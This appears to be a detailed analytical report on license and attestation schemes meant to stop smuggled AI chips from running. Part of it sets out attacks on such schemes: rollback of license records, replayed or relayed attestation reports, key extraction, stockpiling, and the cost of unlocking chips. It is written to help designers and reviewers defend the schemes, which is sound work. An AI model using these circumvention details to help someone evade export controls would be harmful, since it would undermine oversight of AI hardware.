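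Each license reveals up to 50 bits to the owner. Petrie allows for 100 licenses over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. A new nonce would then select about 25 bits that the owner doesn't know. Those bits have 2^25 possible combinations, so he estimates that the block would resist guessing for about a year at one guess per second.

This estimate is too high if the block selects new positions after each wrong guess. For any one position, the owner has a 50% chance of knowing the bit, and otherwise has a 50% chance of guessing it:

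1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

The chance of getting all 50 right is therefore (3/4)^50, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one guess per second, the owner would succeed after about 20 days on average. Petrie used the average of 25 unknown bits, but some nonces select far fewer, and the owner succeeds mostly on those. Each success permits a month's work, so the owner could gain permitted work faster than the chip used it up.

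The 20-day figure assumes that the owner knows exactly half the bits. If the earlier nonces were random, some positions would have repeated, so 100 licenses would reveal only about 39% of the bits and the average wait would be about 2.2 years. But the issuer cannot verify that a nonce came from the block. An owner could send an invented nonce that lists only unrevealed positions. The owner could not use the resulting license but would learn 50 new bits from it, so Petrie's worst case is the right one to design for.

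Restarts are a bigger danger, because the block needs a new license after each one. If it restarted weekly for five years, it might use 320 licenses. Even if the nonces were random, those licenses would reveal about 80% of the bits, and the average wait would fall to just over three minutes. Petrie notes that his figures assume infrequent resets.

Larger numbers help a great deal. This table assumes 100 licenses with no overlap, and a new nonce for every guess:

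| Bits stored in each block | Bits in each license | Share revealed | Average wait at one guess per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 50% | 20 days |
| 20,000 | 50 | 25% | 510 years |
| 20,000 | 100 | 50% | 99,000 years |

In the first and last rows, 200 licenses could reveal every bit, so the owner would no longer have to guess. The issuer therefore needs a firm limit on the number of licenses per block, including replacements after power failures.

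As in Petrie's main design, the block should keep its nonce after a wrong guess. With 25 unknown bits, an owner would then need about 194 days on average to find the right combination. But among 10,000 blocks, about 33 would have at least 35 unknown bits, and finding the combination for one of those would take more than 500 years on average. Restarting the chip to get new nonces would erase the other blocks' allowances.

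At 20,000 bits each, 10,000 of these blocks would require 200 million fuses per chip. Using this method for only 500 of the blocks would require 10 million fuses, and an owner who had broken every signature algorithm on the chip would still have to unlock those 500.

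## Proving to the issuer that the protections are switched on

These protections operate inside chips that the issuer may never see. A data center could run firmware with a known flaw, or hold a year's worth of unused licenses, and its license requests would look like any other data center's. To check, the issuer can require attestation, in which a chip signs a report of its own state with its device key.

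Petrie rates attestation as medium importance, below firmware verification and rollback protection. That seems right, because a chip that checks its licenses properly will halt without them whether or not it reports anything. Reports mainly help the issuer find chips that are out of date or whose owners are preparing for a cutoff.

### What the report should contain

A useful report can be very short:

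| Field | Size | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | 8 bytes | Which chip the report describes |
| Issuer's nonce | 16 bytes | That the report is new |
| Digest of the running firmware | 32 bytes | Whether the firmware is a genuine release |
| Running version | 2 bytes | Which release is running |
| Minimum version | 2 bytes | Which older releases the fuses still allow |
| Last license used | 4 bytes | How many licenses the owner still has in reserve |
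| Days of work left | 1 byte | How long the chip can run before it needs another license |
| Settings | 2 bytes | Whether rollback protection is on, and which issuer key the chip accepts |

The total is 67 bytes, plus a signature.

### The exchange, step by step

1. The issuer generates a nonce for one device ID, records the time, and sends the nonce to the owner, who passes it to the chip.
2. The chip puts together the report. It computed the firmware digest at start-up, before that firmware ran, and it now reads the minimum version from its fuses and the last license number from its protected record.
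3. The chip signs the report with its device key.
4. The owner sends the issuer the report and the chip's certificates.
5. The issuer checks the certificate chain. It starts from its own copy of the manufacturer's root key and confirms that each key in the chain signed the certificate for the next one, down to the device key. It also checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of them.
6. The issuer checks the signature on the report, then checks that the nonce and device ID are the ones from step 1.
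7. The issuer compares the other fields with the values it expects. If they are acceptable, it signs the next license.

Once the issuer has checked a chip's certificates, it can store the public key in its ledger. The owner then doesn't have to send the certificates again, although the issuer should keep checking for revocations.

Suppose the issuer requires release 9, allows two unused licenses per chip, and has signed licenses up to number 52 for chip 7. The chip sends this report:

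| Field | Expected | Reported | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running version | 9 | 9 | Acceptable |
| Minimum version | 9 | 7 | The owner can go back to release 7 or 8 |
| Last license used | 50 or higher | 42 | The owner has ten unused licenses |
| Rollback protection | On | On | Acceptable |

An issuer that looked only at the running version would sign license 53.

The issuer needs the expected firmware digests from the manufacturer before each release. If it added them four days late, every owner who updated promptly would fail the check in the meantime. Since a refusal can halt an honest owner's chips within days, the issuer might respond to a first failure with one short-term license and a warning.

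The report's reliability depends on the firmware that writes it. If the running firmware could use the device key directly, an owner who took control of a flawed release could sign a report containing any numbers they liked. A safer design gives each release its own signing key, which the chip derives at start-up from the firmware's digest and certifies with the device key. A compromised release 6 could then still misreport how many licenses the chip had used, but it couldn't sign as release 9. Start-up measurements can't reveal an attack on firmware that is already running. If the owner exploits a flaw in release 9 after the chip starts, the chip will still report release 9 with the correct digest.

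### Why the running version isn't enough

A chip can sign an accurate report of the firmware version it is running, but the report is out of date as soon as the owner restarts the chip with firmware that predates the licensing scheme.

The minimum version doesn't have this problem, because the fuses that store it can't be reset. If a chip's minimum is 9 today, it will never be lower than 9, so the issuer needs proof only once for each increase. Petrie wasn't sure whether current chips include the minimum in their reports, but hoped that manufacturers could add it as another field.

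The chip has to read this number from the fuses, not from the firmware image. A release can call for a minimum of 9 before the chip has burned the fuses for it, so a chip that copied the number from the image could report a protection it didn't yet have. The settings field matters too, because the minimum has no effect if someone has turned off rollback protection.

The issuer can't use attestation to check a chip whose owner has stopped requesting licenses. If an owner has registered 10,000 chips and only 9,400 send reports, the other 600 may be broken, in storage, sold, or running old firmware without a license. The issuer can't tell why from the missing reports alone, but it can give an inspector the 600 device IDs to look for.

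### Stockpiling

Suppose each license is numbered and lasts 30 days, and the issuer sends two a month for each chip in case one gets lost. A chip that runs constantly uses one a month, and its owner saves the other. After ten months the owner has ten unused licenses. If the issuer then stops signing licenses, the chip can run for another 300 days after its current license expires.

Sending only one license a month makes stockpiling more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because the owner can leave a chip switched off and save every license. If the chip cost $30,000 and would last five years, leaving it idle for ten months would waste about $4,900 of its price. Few companies would pay that, but one that expected to stop receiving licenses might.

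Petrie suggests that the issuer require attested proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before it signs more. The issuer subtracts the last license used from the last one signed, and refuses to sign another if the difference is too large. The longest a chip can then run after the issuer stops signing is the current license plus the unused ones:

| Unused licenses allowed | With 30-day licenses | With 6.4-day licenses |
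|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 days | 6.4 days |
| 1 | 60 days | 12.8 days |
| 2 | 90 days | 19.2 days |
| 10 | 330 days | 70.4 days |

An owner with ten unused short-term licenses can run out sooner than one with two unused long-term ones. An issuer that can automate renewals may therefore gain more from shortening license terms than from policing how many unused licenses owners hold.

Reports of license use have two loopholes. First, if the chip lets the owner load licenses early, the owner can load all ten in a row. The chip will then report all ten as used while its allowance still holds 300 days of work, so the report should include the days of work left. Petrie's 2024 chip avoids this problem by loading a license only at start-up or when its allowance runs out. Second, the owner can report license 52 as used, restore an older copy of the chip's record, and run the last ten licenses again. If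 a later report shows a lower number than an earlier one, the issuer has proof of a rollback, but a careful owner would wait until the record was back at 52 before reporting again.

Nonces limit stockpiling even if chips send no use reports, because an owner can save only one license for each open nonce. A chip in storage has no open nonce, so it can't collect licenses. If a chip allowed ten open nonces, the owner could save licenses for 300 days of work, but only while the power stayed on. If restarts happened at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance of going 300 days without one would be about 1 in 22,000. Backup power would improve those odds, but the owner would also have to avoid every crash and repair that needs a restart.

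### False reports

An owner may send an old report from a time when the chip was compliant. The issuer sends a new nonce with each request, so it can reject a report that contains an old one. Replay only helps the owner with values that can get worse for the issuer, such as the running version or the location. An old report of the minimum version or the last license used can only understate the true number, as long as the memory that stores it resists rollback.

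The issuer's nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the issuer created the nonce, but the chip's state may have changed since it signed, so the issuer should reject reports that arrive too late. If licenses also use nonces, the chip can put its pending license nonce in the report, and the issuer can sign a license for that nonce. The issuer then doesn't need to send a separate nonce of its own. An owner who replays an old report gets a license that the chip won't accept, unless the chip has stayed on since it signed the report. In that case, the chip is still running the same firmware, as long as firmware can change only at a restart.

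A relayed report comes from a different chip than the one the issuer asked about. If the issuer checks only that some genuine chip signed its nonce, the owner can send every request to one compliant chip and use its reports for 999 others. To prevent this, the issuer should check the signature with the public key of the chip it asked about, and make each license valid only for the chip that signed the report. The device key also has to be on the same piece of silicon that does the AI work. If a separate security chip on the circuit board signed the reports, an owner might connect a compliant one to a GPU with old firmware.

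Neither check helps if the owner has extracted the device key, because they can then write any report for that chip. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server extracts attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors. The attacker can then use those keys to undermine the attestation that protects AI work on NVIDIA GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their products' security guarantees don't cover this kind of physical attack, and NVIDIA said physical controls reduce the risk.

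Those replies make sense for a cloud customer, who can choose a data center with good guards, but they offer little to a license issuer because the guards work for the chip's owner.

An owner who extracts a device key can forge the chip's reports to hide outdated firmware, a stockpile of licenses or a change of location, but can't forge licenses, which need the issuer's key. The issuer can limit the damage by capping how many licenses it signs per chip each month, whatever the reports show. An owner who forges use reports could then save licenses only for chips that were idle. An inspector can also check the minimum firmware version without relying on the device key, by trying to start the chip with an older signed release. If the minimum really is 9, the chip will refuse release 8.

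### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the identity and location of GPUs, in 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free. The requirement NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 covers neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US. The results are for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

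The announcement doesn't explain how the tool determines location. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses data from the server and the delay in communications. The delay puts an upper limit on distance. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so if a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, whatever answered is at most 1,000 km away, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A slow answer proves much less, because the chip could be far away or the network could be congested. The GPU must also sign the answer with its own key, or a different machine could send it.

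Fleet Intelligence doesn't license chips. NVIDIA's announcement describes no way to make a GPU stop working, and doesn't mention minimum firmware versions or anything like a usage allowance. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, far fewer than the upper estimate of 1.5 million smuggled ones, whose owners have no reason to install it.

A location check also can't show who controls a chip. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how suppliers shipped billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to Megaspeed without an export license because it was a Singapore-based company on paper. McGuire adds that investigators will determine whether NVIDIA knew that Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company or was diverting chips, and that they still need to establish how many chips went to which data centers. A location check could catch only the chips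 that had left for China. Still, the tool gives NVIDIA and its customers practice in collecting regular reports from many GPUs, which a licensing scheme would also need.

### The Chip Security Act

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by July its supporters expected to attach it and two other chip bills to the Senate's annual defense bill. In mid-November, Rehman expected the defense bill's final text in December. McGuire thinks Congress will probably pass three export control measures by the end of the year, presumably including the Chip Security Act.

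The Act would not necessarily lead to signed reports from chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists attestations among the possible mechanisms, but these are legal attestations, meaning formal statements by a company. Rehman notes that the Commerce Department would choose among the mechanisms and that one would be enough.

The deadlines are also long. In the committee's version, the first mechanisms would become mandatory within a year of enactment, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the Act became law this month, stronger mechanisms might not be mandatory until December 2030, when many chips sold today would be near the end of their useful lives.

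The Act would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a rule requiring notice to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in permitted hands. The requirement would cover evidence of attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to create work for only ten more full-time employees at BIS, so software would have to do most of the checking if many notices came in.

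Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill that would go further, directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from booting without the proper export license. The boot restriction would be much closer to offline licensing.

### Sites that won't send data out

Some owners keep their data centers cut off from the internet and will object to sending out any reports. A license report can work there because it is small enough for someone to carry by hand, unlike a location check based on delay, which needs a live connection.

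The reports could be sent by email or through a web portal, as Petrie suggests for license requests. Each report is 131 bytes with a 64-byte ECDSA signature, so reports from 10,000 chips would total about 1.3 MB. With the smallest ML-DSA signature, a report is about 2,500 bytes, which fits in one large printed QR code.

A guard can also read almost everything in the report. The device ID should be in the site's inventory, the nonce should match the one that came in, and the firmware digest should match the manufacturer's published value. The other fields are small numbers with a narrow range of sensible values. Rounding the remaining work to whole days helps because someone could hide data in the last digits of an exact cycle count.

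The guard can't check the signature, which looks like random data, so the signature could be used to leak secrets. At 57 reports per chip per year, ECDSA signatures from 10,000 chips would total about 36 MB a year. Sending out a terabyte of model weights this way would take about 27,000 years, but a single signature has room for a 32-byte encryption key. An owner who won't accept that risk could let an inspector verify the signatures on site and take out only a list of the chips that passed.

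The issuer's nonce adds a delay, because someone has to bring it in before the chips can sign their reports. To avoid an extra trip, the issuer can put the nonce for the next report in each license file. But the chip could then sign that report at any time after the license arrives, so the running version in the report may be weeks out of date when the issuer reads it. The minimum version will still be reliable.

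Owners may also worry about what the issuer learns, because a count of used licenses shows roughly how busy each chip has been and could reveal when a company was training a large model. The issuer could infer much of this from the license requests anyway, and longer licenses make the count less informative. O'Gara and colleagues argue that such schemes need rules on how outsiders may get and use this kind of information.

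## Testing the protocol and estimating what an attack would cost

A license scheme whose design includes all the right checks can still fail because an engineer implemented one incorrectly or because two of them interact badly. Reviewers can look for these mistakes by attacking sample chips and by analyzing the protocol mathematically. Neither method can show that a scheme is unbreakable, so reviewers also have to estimate what an attack would cost and how many chips it would unlock.

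### Tests on sample chips

Suppose that chip 7 has used license 41, requires firmware release 9 or later, and loses its usage allowance when it powers down. The reviewer would run at least these tests:

| Test | Expected result | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Load license 42 twice in a row | The allowance rises only once | The chip accepts a license ID equal to its record |
| Load a license for chip 8 | Chip 7 rejects it, and its record stays at 41 | The chip gets its device ID from the host computer |
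| Copy the memory, use license 42, restore the copy and load license 42 again | The chip rejects the license or halts | The record is in memory that the owner can rewrite |
| Cut the power while the chip accepts license 42 | If the chip credited any work, license 42 is used up | The chip credits work before it records the license |
| Install release 8, first as the main firmware and then as the recovery copy | The chip refuses to run it | The chip doesn't check the recovery copy |
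| Load licenses signed with a test key, another batch's key and a retired key | The chip rejects all three | The chip accepts any key it has ever known |

After each test, the reviewer should load a new, genuine license and confirm that the chip accepts it. Otherwise, a broken chip that rejects every license would pass most of the tests in the table.

A rejected license must not change the record. If the chip updated the record before checking the signature, one unsigned file with a license ID of one million would make the chip refuse every genuine license.

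The power-cut test takes the most work, since the chip may be vulnerable only very briefly. Suppose accepting a license takes 100 milliseconds and the chip is vulnerable for 50 microseconds of that. A cut at a random moment has a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting the vulnerable period, so 2,000 random cuts would have a 37% chance of missing it every time. Making each cut 25 microseconds later than the last would cover the whole process in 4,000 attempts. At one minute per restart, that takes just under three days. If the chip counts licenses with 100 fuses, the reviewer would have to run most of these attempts in a simulation, because each sample chip would soon run out of fuses.

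Tests also cover only the sequences of actions that somebody thought to try. If an owner can take ten actions on a chip, such as restarting it, loading a license or restoring its memory, there are a million possible sequences of six actions.

### Checking every sequence at once

Formal protocol analysis covers all of these sequences with a mathematical model. For a simple license scheme, the model could have three rules:

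1. The issuer can sign a license that contains a device ID and a license ID.
2. A chip accepts a license if the signature is genuine, the device ID is its own and the license ID is larger than its record. It then updates the record and credits the work.
3. The owner can read, copy, drop or send any message, and can restart any chip.

The reviewer also states the property to prove, for example that a chip never credits the same license twice and never credits one that the issuer didn't sign for that chip. A program then tries to prove this for any number of chips, licenses and steps. It may find a proof, find an attack (a sequence of steps that breaks the property), or run out of time or memory first.

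If rule 2 said "at least as large as its record", the program would find an attack in which the issuer signs license 42 and the owner loads it twice. With the correct rule 2, the proof succeeds. But if the reviewer adds a fourth rule that lets the owner replace the chip's record with an earlier copy, the program finds a rollback attack. The proof from the first three rules is mathematically correct, but it doesn't apply to a real chip that keeps its record in ordinary flash, because the owner can restore an earlier copy.

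*Stateful Security Protocol Verification* (2014) gives a real example of this problem. It analyzes a "digital envelope" protocol, which lets someone holding a sealed secret either open it or give up the right to open it. The protocol relies on a TPM, the small security chip in many computers. Its claimed security property failed once the model allowed the TPM to reboot, so a license model that omits restarts would also be incomplete.

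These models are usually symbolic, which means that they treat a signature as a perfect seal that only the key's holder can make. They also treat each nonce as new and impossible to guess. That makes the proofs manageable but hides several of the faults that have broken real systems:

| Fault | Would a symbolic proof reveal it? | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| The chip accepts a license ID equal to its record | Yes | None needed |
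| The owner restores an old record | Only if the model has a rule for it | Restoring the memory of a real chip |
| The owner can predict the chip's nonces | No | Statistical tests, including tests after restarts |
| The issuer repeats the secret number in its signatures | No | Comparing each new signature with earlier ones |
| The firmware copies more bytes than its memory can hold | No | Code review and deliberately malformed files |
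| The manufacturer forgets to raise the minimum firmware version | No | Reading the fuses after each update |

A proof about source code, like El-Hadedy's for the WADJET gate, covers some of what a protocol model leaves out, but only for the component it describes. A careful reviewer would want both a source code proof and a protocol model.

### The flaw in SPDM

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is an industry standard that lets one device check another's identity and firmware. NVIDIA, Intel and Google belong to the organization that writes it. When asked for "measurements", such as a digest of its firmware, a device can reply with a signed report that covers the requester's nonce. A license issuer would use this kind of exchange for attestation.

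*Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) presents the first formal models of the protocol. Until then, its published security analysis was a three-page section of a white paper. The attacker in these models controls the whole network, and in some cases can also get a false certificate for an honest device or steal a session's keys. The paper proves, among other things, that a signed measurement comes from the device that holds the key and arrives unchanged. The models leave out unsigned measurements, which SPDM also allows, because these can't show who sent them. An issuer should reject unsigned measurements for the same reason.

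The work took six or seven person-months, mostly because the researchers had to determine the protocol's behavior from almost 200 pages of prose. Proving each main property then took between three seconds and about four minutes of computer time.

Cremers and colleagues also noted several weak points in SPDM that their proofs didn't rule out. At some stages, SPDM allows counters in place of random nonces and requires that they never repeat, but it also allows device resets, which usually erase working memory and so could make a counter repeat. In one mode, protection against replay can depend entirely on a session number to which each side contributes only two bytes, or 65,536 possible values. The protocol also authenticates keys rather than the devices that hold them, so the issuer has to make sure that each key belongs to the right chip.

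This first analysis missed the most serious flaw. SPDM offers three ways to start a secure session, and a single model of all of them was too large for the software to handle. The researchers therefore analyzed device attestation and each way of starting a session separately, and warned that this could miss attacks that combined them.

They later managed to model the main modes together, in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2025), and found such an attack. It involves two ways of starting a session, one with public keys and one with a secret key that both sides already share:

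1. The attacker starts a public-key session with the device. This doesn't require any secret.
2. The device asks the attacker to prove their identity.
3. The attacker skips that proof and sends the message that normally completes a shared-key session.
4. The device doesn't notice the switch, and treats the attacker as someone who knows the shared key.

Each mode was secure by itself, so the earlier proofs were still correct. A simple repair makes the device remember how each session began and reject a closing message from the other mode. Cremers and colleagues then proved that the repaired protocol resists attacks that mix its modes.

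According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the flaw affects only devices that support both modes and require the other side to identify itself. The entry places the flaw in SPDM's reference software, not in the standard, but the researchers found it in a model of the standard. This matters to a chip designer because a company that wrote its own software from the standard's original text could have made the same mistake without copying any code.

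The flaw lets an attacker deceive the device about who is contacting it, but not deceive the other party about the device, so an owner couldn't use it to forge a chip's attestation report. It would be dangerous if a chip accepted unsigned commands, such as "add 10^15 cycles", from anyone who had opened an authenticated session, but a chip that checks the issuer's signature on every license doesn't have to rely on the session.

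License schemes also tend to add modes over time. Besides ordinary licenses, a chip might accept site licenses, messages that reset its record after a repair, and messages that retire a key. A reviewer should model all of them together, even if that means simplifying each one.

### One-time costs and per-chip costs

Some attacks cost a lot to develop and almost nothing to repeat. Someone who finds a flaw in the firmware, or steals a signing key, can use it on every chip that shares that firmware or trusts that key. Physical attacks also have a development cost, but then require skilled work on each chip. The average cost per chip is

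one-time cost ÷ number of chips + cost of each additional chip.

For illustration, suppose that finding and exploiting a firmware flaw costs $10 million, plus $10 per chip, and that a physical attack costs $5 million to develop, plus $20,000 per chip.

| Chips unlocked | Firmware flaw, average per chip | Physical attack, average per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,010 | $70,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,010 | $20,500 |
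| 1,000,000 | $20 | $20,005 |

The physical attack is cheaper for up to about 250 chips. Beyond that the firmware flaw is cheaper, and its advantage keeps growing.

In Petrie's 2025 threat model, a secret project with $1 billion tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips, so it can spend up to $100,000 on each. NVIDIA doesn't publish prices for its data-center GPUs, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The project could spend about three times the price of a chip on unlocking it. If it also had to buy the chips at $35,000 each, it would have $65,000 left to unlock each one.

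Defeating the protections may not have to cost that much, because the project would compare unlocking a chip with its other options. If it could buy an unlicensed chip of similar performance on the black market for $60,000, it wouldn't pay $80,000 to unlock a licensed one it already had. The chips sold before licensing began therefore limit how much physical protection is worth adding, though stronger protection becomes more useful as those chips wear out.

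Also, only one attacker has to pay the one-time cost. A smuggler with 200 chips couldn't pay $10 million to find a flaw, but could use one that somebody else had published or sold. A state that found a flaw would have good reason to keep it secret, since the manufacturer would fix it once it became known.

### What redundancy adds

To unlock Petrie's chip, an attacker would have to defeat nearly all of its thousands of security blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once.

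That is a strong argument about physical attacks. If altering one block cost $10, altering all 10,000 would cost $100,000, the project's whole budget for one chip. Reliability would be an even bigger obstacle. If each alteration had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive all 10,000. For half the chips to survive, that chance would have to be 99.993%.

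But these calculations assume that the attacker has to defeat each block separately. If all 10,000 blocks are copies of one circuit that accepts an all-zero signature, the attacker can send that signature to every block. An attacker with a stolen license key can sign a valid license for every block, and a computer that signs 10,000 licenses a second would finish a chip in one second. In both cases, the extra blocks add almost nothing to the attacker's costs.

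The same is true if an owner can avoid the blocks altogether. Petrie describes an attack in which someone rewrites their AI software to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. The rewriting has to be done only once, and the software then runs on every chip of that design. He proposes checking the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks control every path.

Putting different block designs on the same chip helps more than adding copies of one design. Suppose each design has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can find. With two designs, the chance that both have one is 1%. But the designs may also share a source of flaws, such as the tool that produced their circuits. If that source has a 2% chance of introducing a flaw that defeats every design, the total risk is about 3% with two designs and 2.1% with three, and adding more can't bring it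 below 2%. Petrie also suggests producing several physical layouts from one circuit design. This would make physical attacks harder to automate but wouldn't remove a logical flaw, because every layout would have the same logic.

Ansari compares Petrie's blocks with a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor is easier to protect from physical attack than blocks exposed across the chip, but it is a single point of failure, while the blocks have redundancy. A third option, and the cheapest, would be to reuse the performance counters already in NVIDIA's chips. Ansari considers it the weakest of the three against an unwilling owner, because firmware can reach the counters and NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

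A backdoor added during manufacturing could also defeat every block. Petrie recommends taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing their circuits with the approved design. If 1% of the chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time, but the inspectors would still have to recognize the change.

### Does the firmware have to be near perfect?

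The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argues that a licensing mechanism must be "near perfect" to have long-term value, whether engineers build it in hardware or firmware. He expects a state to extract the firmware, search it for flaws, and try to steal the source code and break into the computers of the engineers who wrote it. One memory error that let a chip's owner run their own code could unlock every chip. In his view, an acceptable design would make the cost of an attack rise at least in proportion to the number of chips.

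CNAS pointed to the iPhone's security processor as evidence that this kind of protection can last. Rohlf agrees that the processor has largely held up, but replies that unlocking an iPhone is worth far less than escaping an export control, so attackers would invest much more in breaking a license scheme. He also doubts that patches would work as they do for ordinary software, because the adversary has the chips.

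The issuer can respond to a flaw by using licenses to force updates, with anti-rollback fuses to prevent chips from returning to the flawed version. This limits how many more chips the flaw can unlock, but it doesn't recover chips whose owner has already removed the license check.

Another reply is that the scheme doesn't have to work alone. Like CNAS, Ansari thinks protections can be enough if they make tampering evident to inspectors. A firmware attack leaves no broken seal, but an inspector could load a used license on a random sample of chips to see whether any accept it. If the owner had unlocked 5% of the chips at a site, a sample of 60 would include at least one unlocked chip about 95% of the time. The owner might put the genuine firmware back before the visit, so the inspector should also look at evidence from outside the chips. Ansari notes that data centers already meter their electricity.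 If 10,000 chips that use 700 watts each drew close to 7 megawatts all month, but the issuer had licensed only enough work for half of them, the inspector would have reason to suspect unlicensed use. These checks don't help if a state has refused entry to inspectors.

A delay is also useful even if the scheme eventually fails. If an owner needed 18 months to find a flaw after the issuer stopped signing, a chip with a five-year life would lose 30% of it. New chips could ship with the flaw fixed. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, a flaw in every chip in use today would affect only about a fifth of the total computing power in two years.

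An owner who expects a cutoff can start looking for flaws on the day the chips arrive. An owner who found one and kept it secret could use it as soon as the licenses stopped, so the issuer can rely on a delay only against owners who didn't prepare.

Rohlf is therefore probably right about a hostile state that holds many chips and has years to study them. His standard is too strict for smugglers and for companies that fear discovery, because they can't easily pay for such research and lose a lot if caught. But firmware might have to resist attacks until something better replaces it. Ansari quotes a CNAS estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By that estimate, firmware licensing that started today would have to last five and a half to eight years.

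### AI systems that find firmware flaws

The cost of finding a flaw appears to be falling quickly. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a critical bug in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use in the firmware that starts a computer. The flawed code runs when a machine loads its operating system over a network. An attacker who can reach the machine then can send oversized error messages that overflow a fixed area of memory and at least crash the machine. If they know the exact firmware build, they can also run their own code.

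Google's system, built on its Gemini models, found the bug in May 2026. An unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September, working only from the code. People had missed it before, although maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and automated testing projects had targeted it, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*.

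Google's researchers then built a working attack in their laboratory. Their code repaired the damaged memory to prevent a crash and disabled the firmware's signature checks. The machine started an unsigned operating system while its settings still showed Secure Boot as enabled.

This bug affects the host computer, which the owner already controls, and not the firmware check inside the GPU, so it wouldn't unlock a licensed AI chip. But a similar mistake in the code that reads license files would be very serious. The owner could use a malformed file to take control of the chip, even though the chip had started genuine firmware and passed every version check.

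The public advisory came out on 22 October, about five months after Google's discovery, and computer makers were still releasing the fix for individual models in December. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) says the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. A second team had found the same bug while it was supposed to be secret. One case can't show how often that happens, but a license issuer shouldn't assume that a flaw will stay hidden while owners prepare for an update. The 30 days' notice suggested earlier may be too long for a serious flaw.

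An AI chip maker could respond faster, because it wouldn't have to wait for dozens of computer makers. It would also be less likely to have unmaintained code like the part of EDK II that contained the bug, which had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

AI systems are also finding many flaws. OpenAI announced that one of its models found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). A license checker should have far fewer flaws because it has far less code than Linux, but a single flaw can be enough for the chip's owner to bypass it.

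A reviewer can use the same tools before release, but a single run that finds no flaws is weak evidence that the firmware is secure. ONEKEY's *AI Alone Is Not Enough for Firmware Security* (2026) points out that a model can find new flaws each time it examines the same code. Anthropic's Mythos model needed about 1,000 runs to find several dozen flaws in one component. ONEKEY sells firmware analysis, so it has an interest in saying that AI models aren't enough, but its point about repeated runs is sound. If a single run had a 0.5% chance of finding a particular flaw, 100 runs would have a 39% chance of finding it, and 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance. At $100 a run, 1,000 runs would cost $100,000, or 0.01% of the budget of Petrie's secret project. The reviewer should spend at least as much on the search as an attacker would.

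Even then the reviewer has the harder task. If the firmware had 20 flaws and the reviewer had a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 20 would be only 36%. But the reviewer has access to the source code and can search first. The reviewer can also ask the manufacturer to remove features, which reduces the amount of code that has to be right.

AI can write tests for the circuits as well. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had an automated system study one module of an open-source AI accelerator from NVIDIA. The system identified what needed protection, described a likely attack and wrote the tests. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 requests to other parts of the chip without checking whether the sender had permission. The remaining request went to an unused address that the test didn't monitor.

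Those 30 results all came from the same missing check, so they amount to one finding. Hasan and colleagues make clear that it may not be a vulnerability in a finished chip, because another circuit could block unauthorized requests before they reach the module. They also stress that people should confirm AI-written findings with simulations or formal proofs. A reviewer of a license scheme would have to trace every route a request could take to the license circuits.

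So far, AI seems to reduce the one-time cost of an attack much more than the cost per chip. A model can search firmware without touching the hardware, but someone still has to open each chip and alter its circuits. Axel York Poschmann argues in TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* (2026) that hardware flaws still require specialists. If he is right, the case for checking licenses in fixed circuits has become stronger, provided designers find any logic errors before the chips are made, since no update can fix them afterwards.
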